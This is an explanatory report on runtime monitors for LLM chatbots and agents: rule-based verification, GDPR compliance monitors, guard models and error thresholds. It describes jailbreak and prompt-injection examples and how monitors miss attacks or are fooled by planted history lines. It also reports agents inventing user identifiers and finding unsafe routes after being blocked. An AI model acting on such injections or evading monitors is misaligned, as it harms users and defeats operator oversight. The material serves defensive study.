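# Real-time monitoring of chatbots for security failures

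## Chatbots, their built-in defences and where a monitor sits

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Companies use chatbots to handle customer support, search internal documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or changing account details. A chatbot with access to private records or tools can do damage when it goes wrong, so its makers build protections into it. Real-time monitoring adds a separate component that checks for forbidden activity while the chatbot is in use and can intervene. Whether the monitor catches what the built-in protections miss depends on what each can observe, which in turn depends on how the chatbot's parts fit together.

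### One request, step by step

An intent-based chatbot sorts each message into one of a fixed set of purposes, such as "track a parcel" or "cancel an order", and gives an answer that a developer designed in advance. A generative chatbot composes each answer with a large language model (LLM), a program that learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, so nobody reviews the answer before it appears. In *RV4Chatbot*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024) consider intent-based chatbots easier to control but still capable of unsafe behaviour. For example, a chatbot for laying out a factory floor might accept a request to put a robot where another object already stands.

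When a customer of an online shop types "My parcel never arrived, can I have my money back?" into a generative support chatbot, that sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. The application puts instructions from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, in front of it. These instructions, called the system prompt, set the chatbot's role and limits, such as refunding no more than a certain sum and keeping internal notes private. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares the system prompt to the core logic of a traditional program, with the model as the engine that executes it. However, a language model only tends to follow its instructions, whereas a processor executes its program exactly.

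*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a request into eight stages. The user's message arrives (1), and the application's coordinating code looks up which tools (software such as an order database or a payment service) the chatbot may use (2). The code sends the model a combined prompt (3), which often includes passages from company documents or notes from earlier conversations. The model returns a plan, such as looking up the customer's order (4). The code runs the lookup (5), puts the result into a new prompt (6), gets the final answer from the model (7) and displays it (8). The middle stages can repeat, for example when the chatbot finds the order, checks with the courier and then issues the refund.

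The model requests a tool call by producing text, and ordinary code carries it out. Because the model never accesses the database directly, a check can be placed between the request and its execution. Early LLM applications had no such place for a check because they had no tools. *Securing the Agent* (2026) recounts that they only turned a prompt into text. Document search and tool loops came later, and each new layer inherited the security gaps of the ones before it.

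### What counts as a security failure

A security failure occurs when a chatbot discloses, does or helps with something that its operator's security rules forbid. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer someone else's address, that is a security failure, even if the address is correct and nobody attacked the system. If it tells the customer they have sixty days to return goods when they have thirty, or insults them, it has been wrong or rude but hasn't broken a security rule.

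Sources differ on which chatbot failures count as security failures. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, places misinformation seventh among its ten main risks for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Zhang and colleagues also include misinformation among their fourteen categories of threat. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set out what the company pays outside researchers to report, exclude factual errors and jailbreaks in a user's own session but cover attacks that change a victim's account. SecurityWeek describes a similar split in a Google bounty programme for AI products, and quotes the company's view that a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with content.

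That reason concerns how best to collect reports and does not settle whether a jailbreak is a security matter. A jailbreak fits the definition when the operator forbids the help in question, because the user has got round a rule. Misinformation stays outside the definition because finding it requires knowing the truth about parcels, medicines or tax law, which is a different job from noticing a broken rule.

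A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the user starts a storytelling game, has a character explain the logic of a break-in, and then asks for working code on the character's behalf. Prompt injection is text that the chatbot wrongly treats as an authoritative instruction. In the direct form, the user supplies the text, for example by telling a financial chatbot that it is now in debugging mode and should print the last ten credit card numbers. In the indirect form, the text is in something the chatbot reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. The recruiter plays no part in the attack and may never see the line.

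Harm occurs when a jailbreak or injection succeeds, or when the chatbot fails without being attacked. An injection can cause a data leak, as in the 2025 flaw that let a crafted email extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Users can also cause a leak by carelessly typing in confidential data that the system later shows to others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate an unauthorised action with a hypothetical chatbot that searches a user's mailbox and finds a message saying that the search has failed and that the "Project" folder needs deleting. If the chatbot deletes the folder, it does something its user never asked for.

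Any count of what a monitor catches depends on whether it includes failed attacks. A jailbreak attempt that the model refuses is an attack but not a security failure, and a monitor that flags it has caught something the built-in defences had already stopped.

### Defences in the model and in the code

A built-in defence is a protection that is part of the model or the application. Refusal training builds a defence into the model by training it on examples of requests to decline until it reliably declines similar ones. The operator's instructions also rely on the model, because they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

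David C explains the weakness of both by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine never runs the data. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data reach them as one stream of text from which they predict the next fragment. Training a model to favour the operator's words makes it more likely to follow them, but does not make it separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged outsider can trick it into misusing.

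Defences in the code do not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. Authentication establishes who the user is, a permission check compares a requested action with that user's rights, and an output filter removes fixed patterns such as card numbers from the reply. David C puts more trust in such safeguards and passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, commenting on the new list in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), also advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". A chatbot with no delete tool cannot delete anything, however an attacker words the request, so a monitor cannot add any protection against deletion.

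But code has gaps too. Some are ordinary bugs. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports one, a failure in email verification that let outsiders into Instagram accounts through a Meta AI tool. Other gaps are harder to close. In the mailbox example, the user owns the "Project" folder and may delete it, so a permission check lets the deletion through. The Willison–Bista rule would stop it by withdrawing the delete tool as soon as the model read a stranger's email, but an assistant that can do nothing about the mail it reads is much less useful. A monitor could help by catching actions that the permissions allow but the user didn't want.

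### What a monitor can observe

A runtime monitor observes a chatbot in use, evaluates what it observes and may intervene. It is separate from the component that decides what the chatbot does. In the design by Gatti and colleagues, a small wrapper inside the chatbot sends the user's recognised intent to an external monitor, which returns a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. If the verdict is true or inconclusive, the chatbot chooses an action, and the wrapper sends that action to the monitor for a second verdict before anything runs. If either verdict is false, the user receives an explanation and the chatbot waits for the next message.

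A generative chatbot can be monitored at more points. An input monitor can examine the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results before the model processes them. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging a tool result that has a sentence in a field meant for a yes or no. Input monitoring can stop an attack early, but it cannot establish whether the model would have refused anyway. An output monitor examines the reply before it reaches the user, but whether a postal address in that reply is a leak depends on who asked for it. Judging input and output together provides some of that context. Separate language models that classify such text are called guard models.

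Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states while it runs, so they need no text. They require access to those states, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

Tool calls are more concrete, because the monitor has the name of the tool, the details of the request and the result. David C recommends logging them partly because attackers rarely succeed at the first try, so a run of failed calls may reveal an attack in preparation. A monitor can also examine a whole session or the whole history of an account. The ordered record of a conversation's messages, tool calls and replies is called its trace. In the storytelling jailbreak, no single message has to look alarming, and Zhang and colleagues propose scoring each turn and watching for a decline across the conversation. Their position paper argues that such signals are worth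 collecting but does not establish how well they work.

Timing matters as much as position. An inline monitor checks each reply or action before it takes effect, so it can stop the refund or withhold the address, but the customer has to wait for the check. A monitor that reviews logs afterwards can take longer and use the complete trace. By then, however, the address has been disclosed, and the operator can only limit the damage by suspending an account, reversing a payment or warning the person whose data leaked.

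### An older relative and a hard case

Ordinary software has had something similar for over a decade: runtime application self-protection, which watches a program from within as the program runs. *Application Layer Intrusion Detection with Combination of Explicit-Rule-Based and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2014) credits the consultancy Gartner with introducing the technique. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with firewalls, which filter network traffic without information about what the program does with it. When self-protection detects a threat, it can block the attack, warn the user, end the session or alert staff. Its attraction is that it can stop an exploit "even if the code had a flaw", as *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) puts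 it. Self-protection can also run in a mode that only monitors. A chatbot monitor run this way, recording verdicts on real traffic without intervening, is called a shadow deployment.

The parallel is limited. Much of the early self-protection software dealt with SQL injection and a few other attacks that leave recognisable technical marks. An attacker can rephrase a prompt injection endlessly, however, and whether a sentence breaks a rule may depend on the conversation around it.

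Self-protection, however, blurs the line between a built-in defence and a monitor, because it runs inside the program it protects. The same problem arises when a vendor ships a classifier as part of a chatbot. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) proposes a system of this sort, in which one language model writes the answer, a second checks both the user's message and the draft, and a coordinator sends the reply only after the second approves. The checker is a separate model, but the customer buys a single chatbot, so the checker could count as either.

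By the definition above it is a monitor, because it is separate from the component that writes the answer, and it observes, judges and can stop the reply. This role makes it a monitor however it is packaged. *Deriving Static Security Testing from Runtime Security Protection for Web Applications* (2021) describes an extreme case, a monitor woven into the program's own source code, and assumes that the monitor affects the program only by halting it. That assumption is a good test for chatbot monitors too, if "halting" also covers holding a reply, raising an alarm or ending a session. A permission check fails the test because it helps determine which records a tool returns. A model instructed to reread its own draft also fails, because the same component writes and judges.

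An output filter can be either a built-in defence or a monitor. Code that masks every card number while assembling the reply is a built-in defence, but the same pattern-matching is a monitor if a separate component uses it to approve or block the finished reply. This distinction is slightly artificial, but any other would have its own odd cases. One based on packaging would be worse, because a vendor could turn a monitor into a built-in defence by selling it as part of the chatbot.

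### Thresholds and errors

Many monitors produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 might score 10,000 conversations, 50 of which contain a security failure.

| | Security failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
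| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real failures that the monitor does not flag, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it does flag, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that it flags, rightly or wrongly, 239 out of 10,000, or about 2.4%. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, only 40 of the 239 flags are correct, about one in six, because harmless conversations far outnumber real failures.

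Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 45 of the 50 failures and flag 597 harmless conversations. The miss rate would fall to 10% and the false positive rate would rise to 6%, so the operator would catch five more failures but get 398 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does and what happens when a conversation is flagged. If flagged conversations only go into a queue for review, the false alarms take up staff time, but an inline monitor that blocks every flagged conversation would turn away 597 customers who did nothing wrong.

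The table also relies on information that the operator of a live chatbot does not have. Staff can review the 239 flagged conversations and separate the real failures from the false alarms, but the ten missed failures are among the 9,761 conversations that staff have no particular reason to open.

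## Rule-based monitors: what theory allows and scripted tests show

Some security rules are exact enough for a monitor to check without a score or a threshold. The monitor needs a record of what has happened and a rule about which sequences of events are acceptable. Computer scientists call this runtime verification, and much of its theory predates the chatbots they now apply it to. The theory establishes which rules a monitor could enforce under ideal conditions. Tests on chatbots show that a monitor's success also depends heavily on whether the record contains the facts that the rule refers to.

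### Verdicts on an unfinished conversation

In runtime verification, a property is a rule that divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The monitor reads a trace one event at a time and gives a verdict after each. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) uses three verdicts because more events may follow. The verdict is false if every possible continuation would break the rule, true if none would, and inconclusive otherwise.

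One of their examples is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program's start-up routine has run. The verdict is inconclusive until one of the two occurs. It then becomes permanently false if the bad event came first, or permanently true if the start-up routine did. Bauer and his co-authors automatically translate such rules into state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Each machine gives a true or false verdict as soon as the events so far determine it. The machines are also small. For a collection of rules from real software projects, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

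### A rule for password-reset links

Suppose a support chatbot helps people who have forgotten their passwords, and its operator allows reset links to go only to addresses already verified for the account. The event verify(a, e) means that the application has confirmed that address e belongs to the holder of account a, and send(a, e) means that a reset link for account a goes to address e. The rule then requires every send(a, e) in the trace to come after a verify(a, e) for the same account and address.

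The monitor keeps a small state machine for each pair of account and address. Each machine starts in the state "Unverified" and can change state only in response to events that concern its pair.

| Current state | Next state after verify(a, e) | Next state after send(a, e) | Verdict in current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violated | Inconclusive |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | True |
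| Violated | Violated | Violated | False |

Here are two traces for account 17, whose holder has verified an old address but not a new one.

| Step | Compliant trace | State for (17, old) | Violating trace | State for (17, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify(17, old) | Verified | verify(17, old) | Unverified |
| 2 | Message: "I forgot my password" | Verified | Message: "Use my new address, I verified it yesterday" | Unverified |
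| 3 | send(17, old) | Verified | send(17, new) | Violated |

In the violating trace, the claim in step 2 does not affect the verdict, because a message does not count as verification. The verdict turns false at step 3. An inline monitor receives that event as a proposal and blocks it, so the link is never sent. A monitor that reads the log afterwards reaches the same verdict, but only once the link is already in someone's mailbox.

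A monitor can reach a permanent verdict of "true" for a single pair, but not for the whole rule, because another address may always appear. The best it can report for the whole rule is "inconclusive", meaning that nothing has gone wrong so far. If customers can remove addresses, the machine also needs an event that leads from "Verified" back to "Unverified", and then even the verdict for a single pair can never be permanently "true".

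Most customers verified their address long before the conversation. A monitor that starts reading when the chat begins would block their legitimate resets, so it has to load the verified addresses first or look them up. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that records the state of the tools along with each call, so rules can refer to such facts.

### What halting can enforce

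In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) gave three conditions that a rule must meet if a monitor is to enforce it only by observing a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. First, whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone. Second, no later step may undo a violation, because the monitor cannot use information about future steps. Third, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. It forbids some bad event, and a finite record is enough to prove that the event occurred.

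Schneider's monitors, which he calls security automata, are state machines that stop a program when its next step has no permitted transition. One with only two states forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. A chatbot operator could use the same machine to forbid outgoing email after the chatbot opens a customer's private notes. The reset rule is also a safety property.

"Every account reported stolen eventually gets suspended" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can rule out a later suspension. Adding a one-minute deadline makes it one, since a trace can show that the minute passed without a suspension. But a monitor still cannot enforce the deadline by halting the chatbot, because the clock keeps running. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how long a user may wait for a resource, and notes that the limit becomes enforceable if it counts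 program steps instead of seconds. The chatbot's operator could similarly require the chatbot to take no other action on an account reported stolen before suspending it.

*VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), checks whole traces against three kinds of rule: one event must precede another, one event must follow another, or an event must never occur. The reset rule is of the first kind. A monitor may be unable to tell whether a rule of the second kind has been broken until the conversation is over.

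Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. He warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule covers only those its author has identified. A chatbot could send a reset link through an email tool or a text-message tool, or type it into the chat. A monitor attached only to the email tool enforces a weaker rule than the operator intended.

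### Holding events back and adding new ones

Most chatbot monitors do something gentler than halting the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can also suppress a single event while the program continues, or insert events of their own. A monitor with both powers is an edit automaton. They required that all its output obey the rule, and that behaviour which already obeyed the rule keep its meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor could succeed by blocking everything.

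How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay events. If it must release each acceptable event before considering the next, and the program can do anything in any order, the powers add nothing, and an edit automaton enforces exactly the safety properties. If it may delay events without changing what they mean, it can enforce any property of finite traces by holding events back until the sequence obeys the rule and then releasing them all. In an example by Ligatti and colleagues, customers at a market take apples and pay for them, in either order. The automaton withholds the first action until the matching one arrives, so to an outside observer the two always appear to happen together.

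A chatbot monitor can hold a reply until it has read the whole text, or hold a refund until the warehouse has registered the returned goods. It cannot hold back an order lookup, because the model needs the result to decide what to do next. If the chatbot proposes to send a reset link to a new address, the monitor could insert a confirmation request to the old one, but it cannot supply the customer's answer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which extends this theory to agents, adds the problem of irreversible effects. For example, a monitor cannot suppress an email after it has been sent.

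Ligatti and colleagues also found that a monitor can enforce more rules when other measures already restrict the program, so built-in protections can complement monitoring. Suppose a rule requires a ledger entry for every refund. Without other protections, a monitor that can only halt the chatbot could not safely allow a refund, because the entry might never follow. If the refund code always writes the entry, the monitor can allow the refund.

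### Rules that compare conversations

Some rules about confidentiality fail Schneider's first condition. Suppose a chatbot must not let one customer's private records affect what it tells another, and it tells Ana that the earliest repair appointment is on Thursday. The reply is harmless if the workshop is closed on Wednesday, but it reveals a little about Ben, another customer, if he has booked that day. The conversation with Ana can be word for word the same in both cases. Determining whether Ben's record made a difference would require knowing what the chatbot would have told Ana without it.

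Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave such rules their name in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property applies to each trace separately, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what a user without clearance observes. For every trace the system can produce, it must also be able to produce one with no secret inputs and the same public events. Access control, however, is a trace property, because a monitor can compare each operation with the requester's rights at that moment.

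A limit on an average can also be a hyperproperty. If a policy limits mean response time across all executions, a single slow execution does not violate it as long as the others are fast enough. Similarly, if a rule allows at most one conversation in ten thousand to disclose an address, a monitor has no basis for calling any single conversation a violation.

The usual solution is a stricter rule that a monitor can check. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stronger policy that rules it out. For example, an operator could forbid the chatbot to access anyone else's records during Ana's session. That would protect Ben, but the chatbot could not find Ana a free appointment without consulting other people's bookings. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the theory to agents and concludes that a monitor cannot enforce rules about the purpose for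 which an agent uses data when they depend on comparing possible runs. A monitor can check that a tool is labelled "customer support", but it cannot establish from one trace that the data was used only for that purpose.

### Rules without an exact test

The theory so far assumes that the monitor can recognise the events in its rule. It can recognise send(a, e) because a tool call has a name and arguments, but there is no exact formal test for "this reply is dangerous". Instructions for handling a toxic chemical may protect one reader and help another to hurt someone, and competent people will disagree about whether such a reply is dangerous. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, describes goals such as "use tools safely" as partial and dependent on context, unlike the explicit requirements that classical software testing relies on.

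A developer can always substitute an exact condition, such as "the reply contains a sixteen-digit number", but that is a different rule, with its own misses and false alarms. Alternatively, a classifier can judge the text and pass its answer to the state machine. *What Can Be Enforced?* defines its strict form of enforcement relative to fixed judgements about the events, so if the classifier labels a dangerous reply harmless, the monitor can follow its rule perfectly and still let the reply through.

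### RV4Chatbot in a simulated factory

Gatti and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by choosing intent-based chatbots, in which a classifier has already turned each sentence into a structured request. In their framework, RV4Chatbot, the decision wrapper has the monitor check the user's intent and then the planned action. If either verdict is false, the chatbot goes back to listening. If the user says "Add a robot in position (3, 5)", the monitor receives the intent "add object" with the coordinates and compares them with the conversation so far.

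The factory chatbot had three rules. A user may not put an object where another one stands. A request such as "on the left of Robot3" must refer to an object that the user has placed and not removed. The classifier's confidence in its reading of a message must exceed 60%. The formula that Gatti and colleagues print for the first rule has an event for adding an object but none for removing one. A monitor applies rules as written, so with this formula it would reject a robot on a spot that the user has since cleared.

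Gatti and colleagues built two versions of the monitor. The version for Rasa, a framework that developers often run on their own machines, needed about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration. However, Rasa chooses each action based on the previous ones, so this version can stop the chatbot only immediately after a wrong action. Gatti and colleagues accepted that it allows recovery but not prevention so that they could leave the rest of the chatbot unchanged. For Dialogflow, Google's cloud platform, they wrote a script that generates an extra component to handle every message and action. This version took more work, but it consults the monitor before an action runs and substitutes an error message if the verdict is false. That difference would be decisive for a rule about reset links, because an attacker may need only one link.

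The experiments used a scripted conversation of twelve messages, all requests to add or remove tables, boxes and robots. Gatti and colleagues ran it without a monitor, with a dummy monitor that always returned "true", and with the real one. A simple script stood in for the virtual factory. They plot the response times without giving figures in the text, and conclude that the monitor did not affect the chatbot's speed. The first message took much longer in Rasa, which they attribute to Rasa's start-up. On detection, they say only that the monitor "always works as expected" and give no count of violations. The tests therefore show that the design works on two real platforms with little delay. They do not measure how many security failures the monitor would catch, and nobody tried to evade it.

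### A compliance monitor for agents

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) addresses the harder case of a generative agent that writes its own replies and chooses its own tool calls. Its monitor, C-Trace, checks four principles from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The agent must have consent before processing data for purposes that require it, use data only for declared purposes, include in each tool call only the data needed for its purpose, and not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for erasure. If an operator adopts these principles as rules, breaking one is a security failure.

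C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools. For each event, it identifies the kinds of personal data present, looks up the purpose in a policy file and tests the four rules. It then forwards, redacts or blocks the event. To redact, it can remove an unnecessary date of birth from a customer lookup and check the lookup again. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, this is suppression plus insertion.

The monitor keeps an accepted trace of the events it allowed, which it uses for later decisions. It also keeps an audit trace of all events, including blocked ones and the reasons for blocking them, so that a human reviewer can see what the agent attempted. In one example, a customer writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, and it records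 the blocked call only in the audit trace.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini: a shopping assistant, an airline assistant, a medical-records assistant and a bank's onboarding assistant. Each agent faced 400 attack conversations. Half were reworded by a language model from a few seed requests, and half opened with a prompt copied from a published attack collection. To judge whether an attack had succeeded, they used a separate program, the oracle, which inspects what gets through without calling the monitor's rules. The results for the shopping assistant show what a monitor gains from remembering the conversation. The middle column gives the comparison with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data in text, which judges each event separately.

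| Successful attacks on the shopping assistant (generated / copied prompts) | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketing without consent | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 40% / 78% | 20% / 78% | 0% / 0% |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 80% / 100% | 24% / 6% | 0% / 0% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 4% / 96% | 4% / 96% | 0% / 0% |

Presidio did well against unnecessary data, which is visible in a single tool call, but did almost nothing against missing consent, which can't be seen from one call alone. C-Trace also let no attacks through on the other three agents, and it flagged none of the harmless conversations. The rule check alone took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

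In these runs, Kahani and colleagues assumed that the monitor identified every kind of personal data correctly. The oracle is separate code, but it applies the same policy to the same kind of trace. The zeros confirm that the program implements its rules properly, because any monitor that does so is bound to score zero under these conditions. Kahani and colleagues write that the monitor detects every violation "by construction".

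With 10% of the data labels randomly hidden, the monitor missed up to 12% of the real violations in a category. With 50% hidden, it missed up to 60%. When spurious labels were added at a rate of 10%, the false positive rate was 16% for the shopping assistant and zero for the bank's assistant. The monitor's logic was the same throughout, so the whole decline came from errors in recognizing personal data in free text.

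Kahani and colleagues also asked a language model to judge 251 of the violations from the text of the law. It agreed with the oracle on 88% of them, but on only 71% of the consent cases. Part of that gap comes from real uncertainty about when the law requires consent, which exact checking cannot remove.

The test also provides little evidence of what C-Trace would add to a chatbot with working defences. Kahani and colleagues configured the agents not to refuse, so that the monitor would get no credit for the model's good behaviour. This is a fair way to isolate the monitor, but the "no monitor" column is therefore not the failure rate of a normally protected product. They also fixed the attacks in advance, so no attacker could learn from being blocked. A model may adapt in this way unprompted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents have invented user identifiers to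 get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one.

### When the history is missing or forged

Rule-based monitoring looks less effective on recordings that other researchers had made for their own purposes. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test suite that uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. The monitor flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

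The recordings contained no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" was never met and the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also transfer money, the monitor caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. An inline monitor with that false-alarm rate would make the chatbot useless for banking. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using such general rules to select cases for human review.

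In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. An inline monitor could in principle have intervened at either point, though replaying a recording cannot show what the agent would have done next.

Translating tool names into events also caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues first detected acknowledgements by looking for the letters "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Before they corrected this and a similar error, the monitor caught only 61.6% of the attacks. In another collection of recorded attacks, one agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The monitor counts the call as approval and raises no alarm, although the agent made the call itself.

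Some recordings contained more useful history, such as where the agent had obtained a payee's details. Rules that used this history separated attacks from honest requests better, but attackers can write to it too. A single planted line defeated a simple check of the payee's origin in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by accepting an origin only if it was tied to the lookup that had produced it, which neither reduced detection nor added false alarms. Similarly, the reset rule can rely on its verify event only if neither the customer nor the model can create one by writing text.

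The contrast with C-Trace's zeros comes mainly from what was recorded, not from the quality of the logic. Kekatos and colleagues ran three other monitoring programs on the second collection, and all three flagged the same 347 of its 483 attacks as MonPoly. Kahani and colleagues designed their agents to record consent and erasure, whereas AgentDojo's recordings lack the events that the approval rules depend on. An operator can fix this by changing the application, rather than the monitor, to record those events.

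### Proof before release and the same rule in code

Model checking is done before anyone uses the system. It examines all possible executions of a precise description of the system and reports any that break the rule. A monitor examines only the execution it observes. Bauer and colleagues explain that monitoring therefore takes much less computation and works on systems whose internals are unknown, while model checking needs a full description and often has too many states to examine. But if a monitor reports no violation, that is not evidence about conversations that have not happened yet.

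It is realistic to describe an intent-based chatbot's behaviour in full. Gatti and colleagues cite earlier work that used the model checker UPPAAL to verify a hotel-booking chatbot's conversation flows at the design stage. They propose combining model checking with runtime monitoring, so that the monitor can skip whatever the model checker has already verified. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a large language model might write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that pre-release proof methods work only for finite workflows that developers specify in advance, while runtime monitors give guarantees only for the next step or a short stretch ahead.

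But an operator can often leave the language model out of the proof. For the reset rule, the operator can assume that the model may request any tool call with any arguments, then prove that the surrounding code never sends a link to an unverified address. The proof guarantees that no jailbreak or prompt injection, including future ones, can break this particular rule. Schneider concludes that a policy needs no enforcement at runtime if analysis proves that the program cannot violate it.

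That makes an ordinary permission check the strongest alternative to a monitor. The function that sends reset links can look up the account's verified addresses and refuse any other. This check applies the same logic as the state machine above in a line or two of code. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that wrote a monitor's checks into the program itself. If every reset link passes through the sending function and the check is correct, a separate monitor will have nothing to block.

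A monitor is more useful when the relevant history is spread over several systems. One database may store consent and another erasure requests, while a third system sends the marketing, and none of them has the whole sequence. Developers could write the check by hand, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, but they would have to rewrite it for every application, and an auditor would have to find it in each. With C-Trace, a new workflow requires changes to the policy file and the data recogniser, but not to the monitor's code. A monitor may be the only option for an operator who buys a chatbot and cannot change its code, provided that the tool calls pass through a system the operator controls.

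The other reason to have both is that a monitor can catch a missing or faulty check in the code, provided it does not share the mistake. None of the three sets of tests measured this. Gatti and colleagues did not compare their monitor with the same rules in the chatbot's code, Kahani and colleagues gave their agents no equivalent checks, and Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings. For the reset rule, the benefit depends on where the monitor gets its verify events. If it reads the same list of addresses as the sending function, an attacker who gets an address onto that list gets past both. A monitor that kept its own record of which addresses customers had confirmed would have a better chance of catching a failure in email verification, such as the one behind the Instagram takeovers.

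## Learned detectors: how they work and how they score on test data

Rules about free text have no exact test, so a monitor needs a classifier that has learned from examples to check them. The classifier can be a guard model trained for the purpose, a general language model instructed to act as a judge, or an activation probe that reads the chatbot's internal states. Researchers have compared all three on collections of harmful and harmless prompts. They differ more clearly in what they cost to run than in accuracy. A detector with an excellent overall score may still miss most attacks once the operator limits false alarms to a level that is practical for a live service.

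### Guard models and prompted judges

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for guard models in 2023. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes it as a language model that receives a list of hazards along with the text, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and names the categories that the text violates. Operators can replace the list because it is part of the input. Guard models range from less than 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and those with 1 billion or more generally need a graphics processor to keep up with a live chat.

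A guard can read the user's message, the finished reply, or the reply as the model writes it. The last option lets the application cut off a harmful answer partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard of this kind, built at the company Astroware AI. After each token (a word or word fragment), it estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply if the estimate reaches 0.975 at any token, which catches very short harmful answers, or 0.70 at two tokens in a row, which catches a gradual drift into unsafe content.

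The first version of Lenin and colleagues' guard relied on the user's question instead of the model's reply. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were unsafe from the first token, so the guard could do well without using the reply. When they tested it on pairs of replies to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Such a guard adds little to refusal training, because it flags a dangerous question even if the model has already declined to answer. They retrained it on 106,043 further replies, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the old and new versions. Across six English test sets, this raised its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe replies caught, from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. False positives fell by 38%.

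Scores like these depend heavily on the test set. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 90.4 on replies from the public collection XSTest, but 44.9 on replies from another, SafeRLHF. The newer and larger Llama Guard 4 does no better overall, scoring 64.4 compared with 65.1 for Llama Guard 3.

A prompted judge needs no special training. The operator writes an instruction, such as "Does this conversation ask for help with a cyberattack?", attaches the conversation and reads the answer. To change the policy, the operator edits the instruction. Some recent guard models also accept a policy that the operator writes, so the two kinds of detector now overlap.

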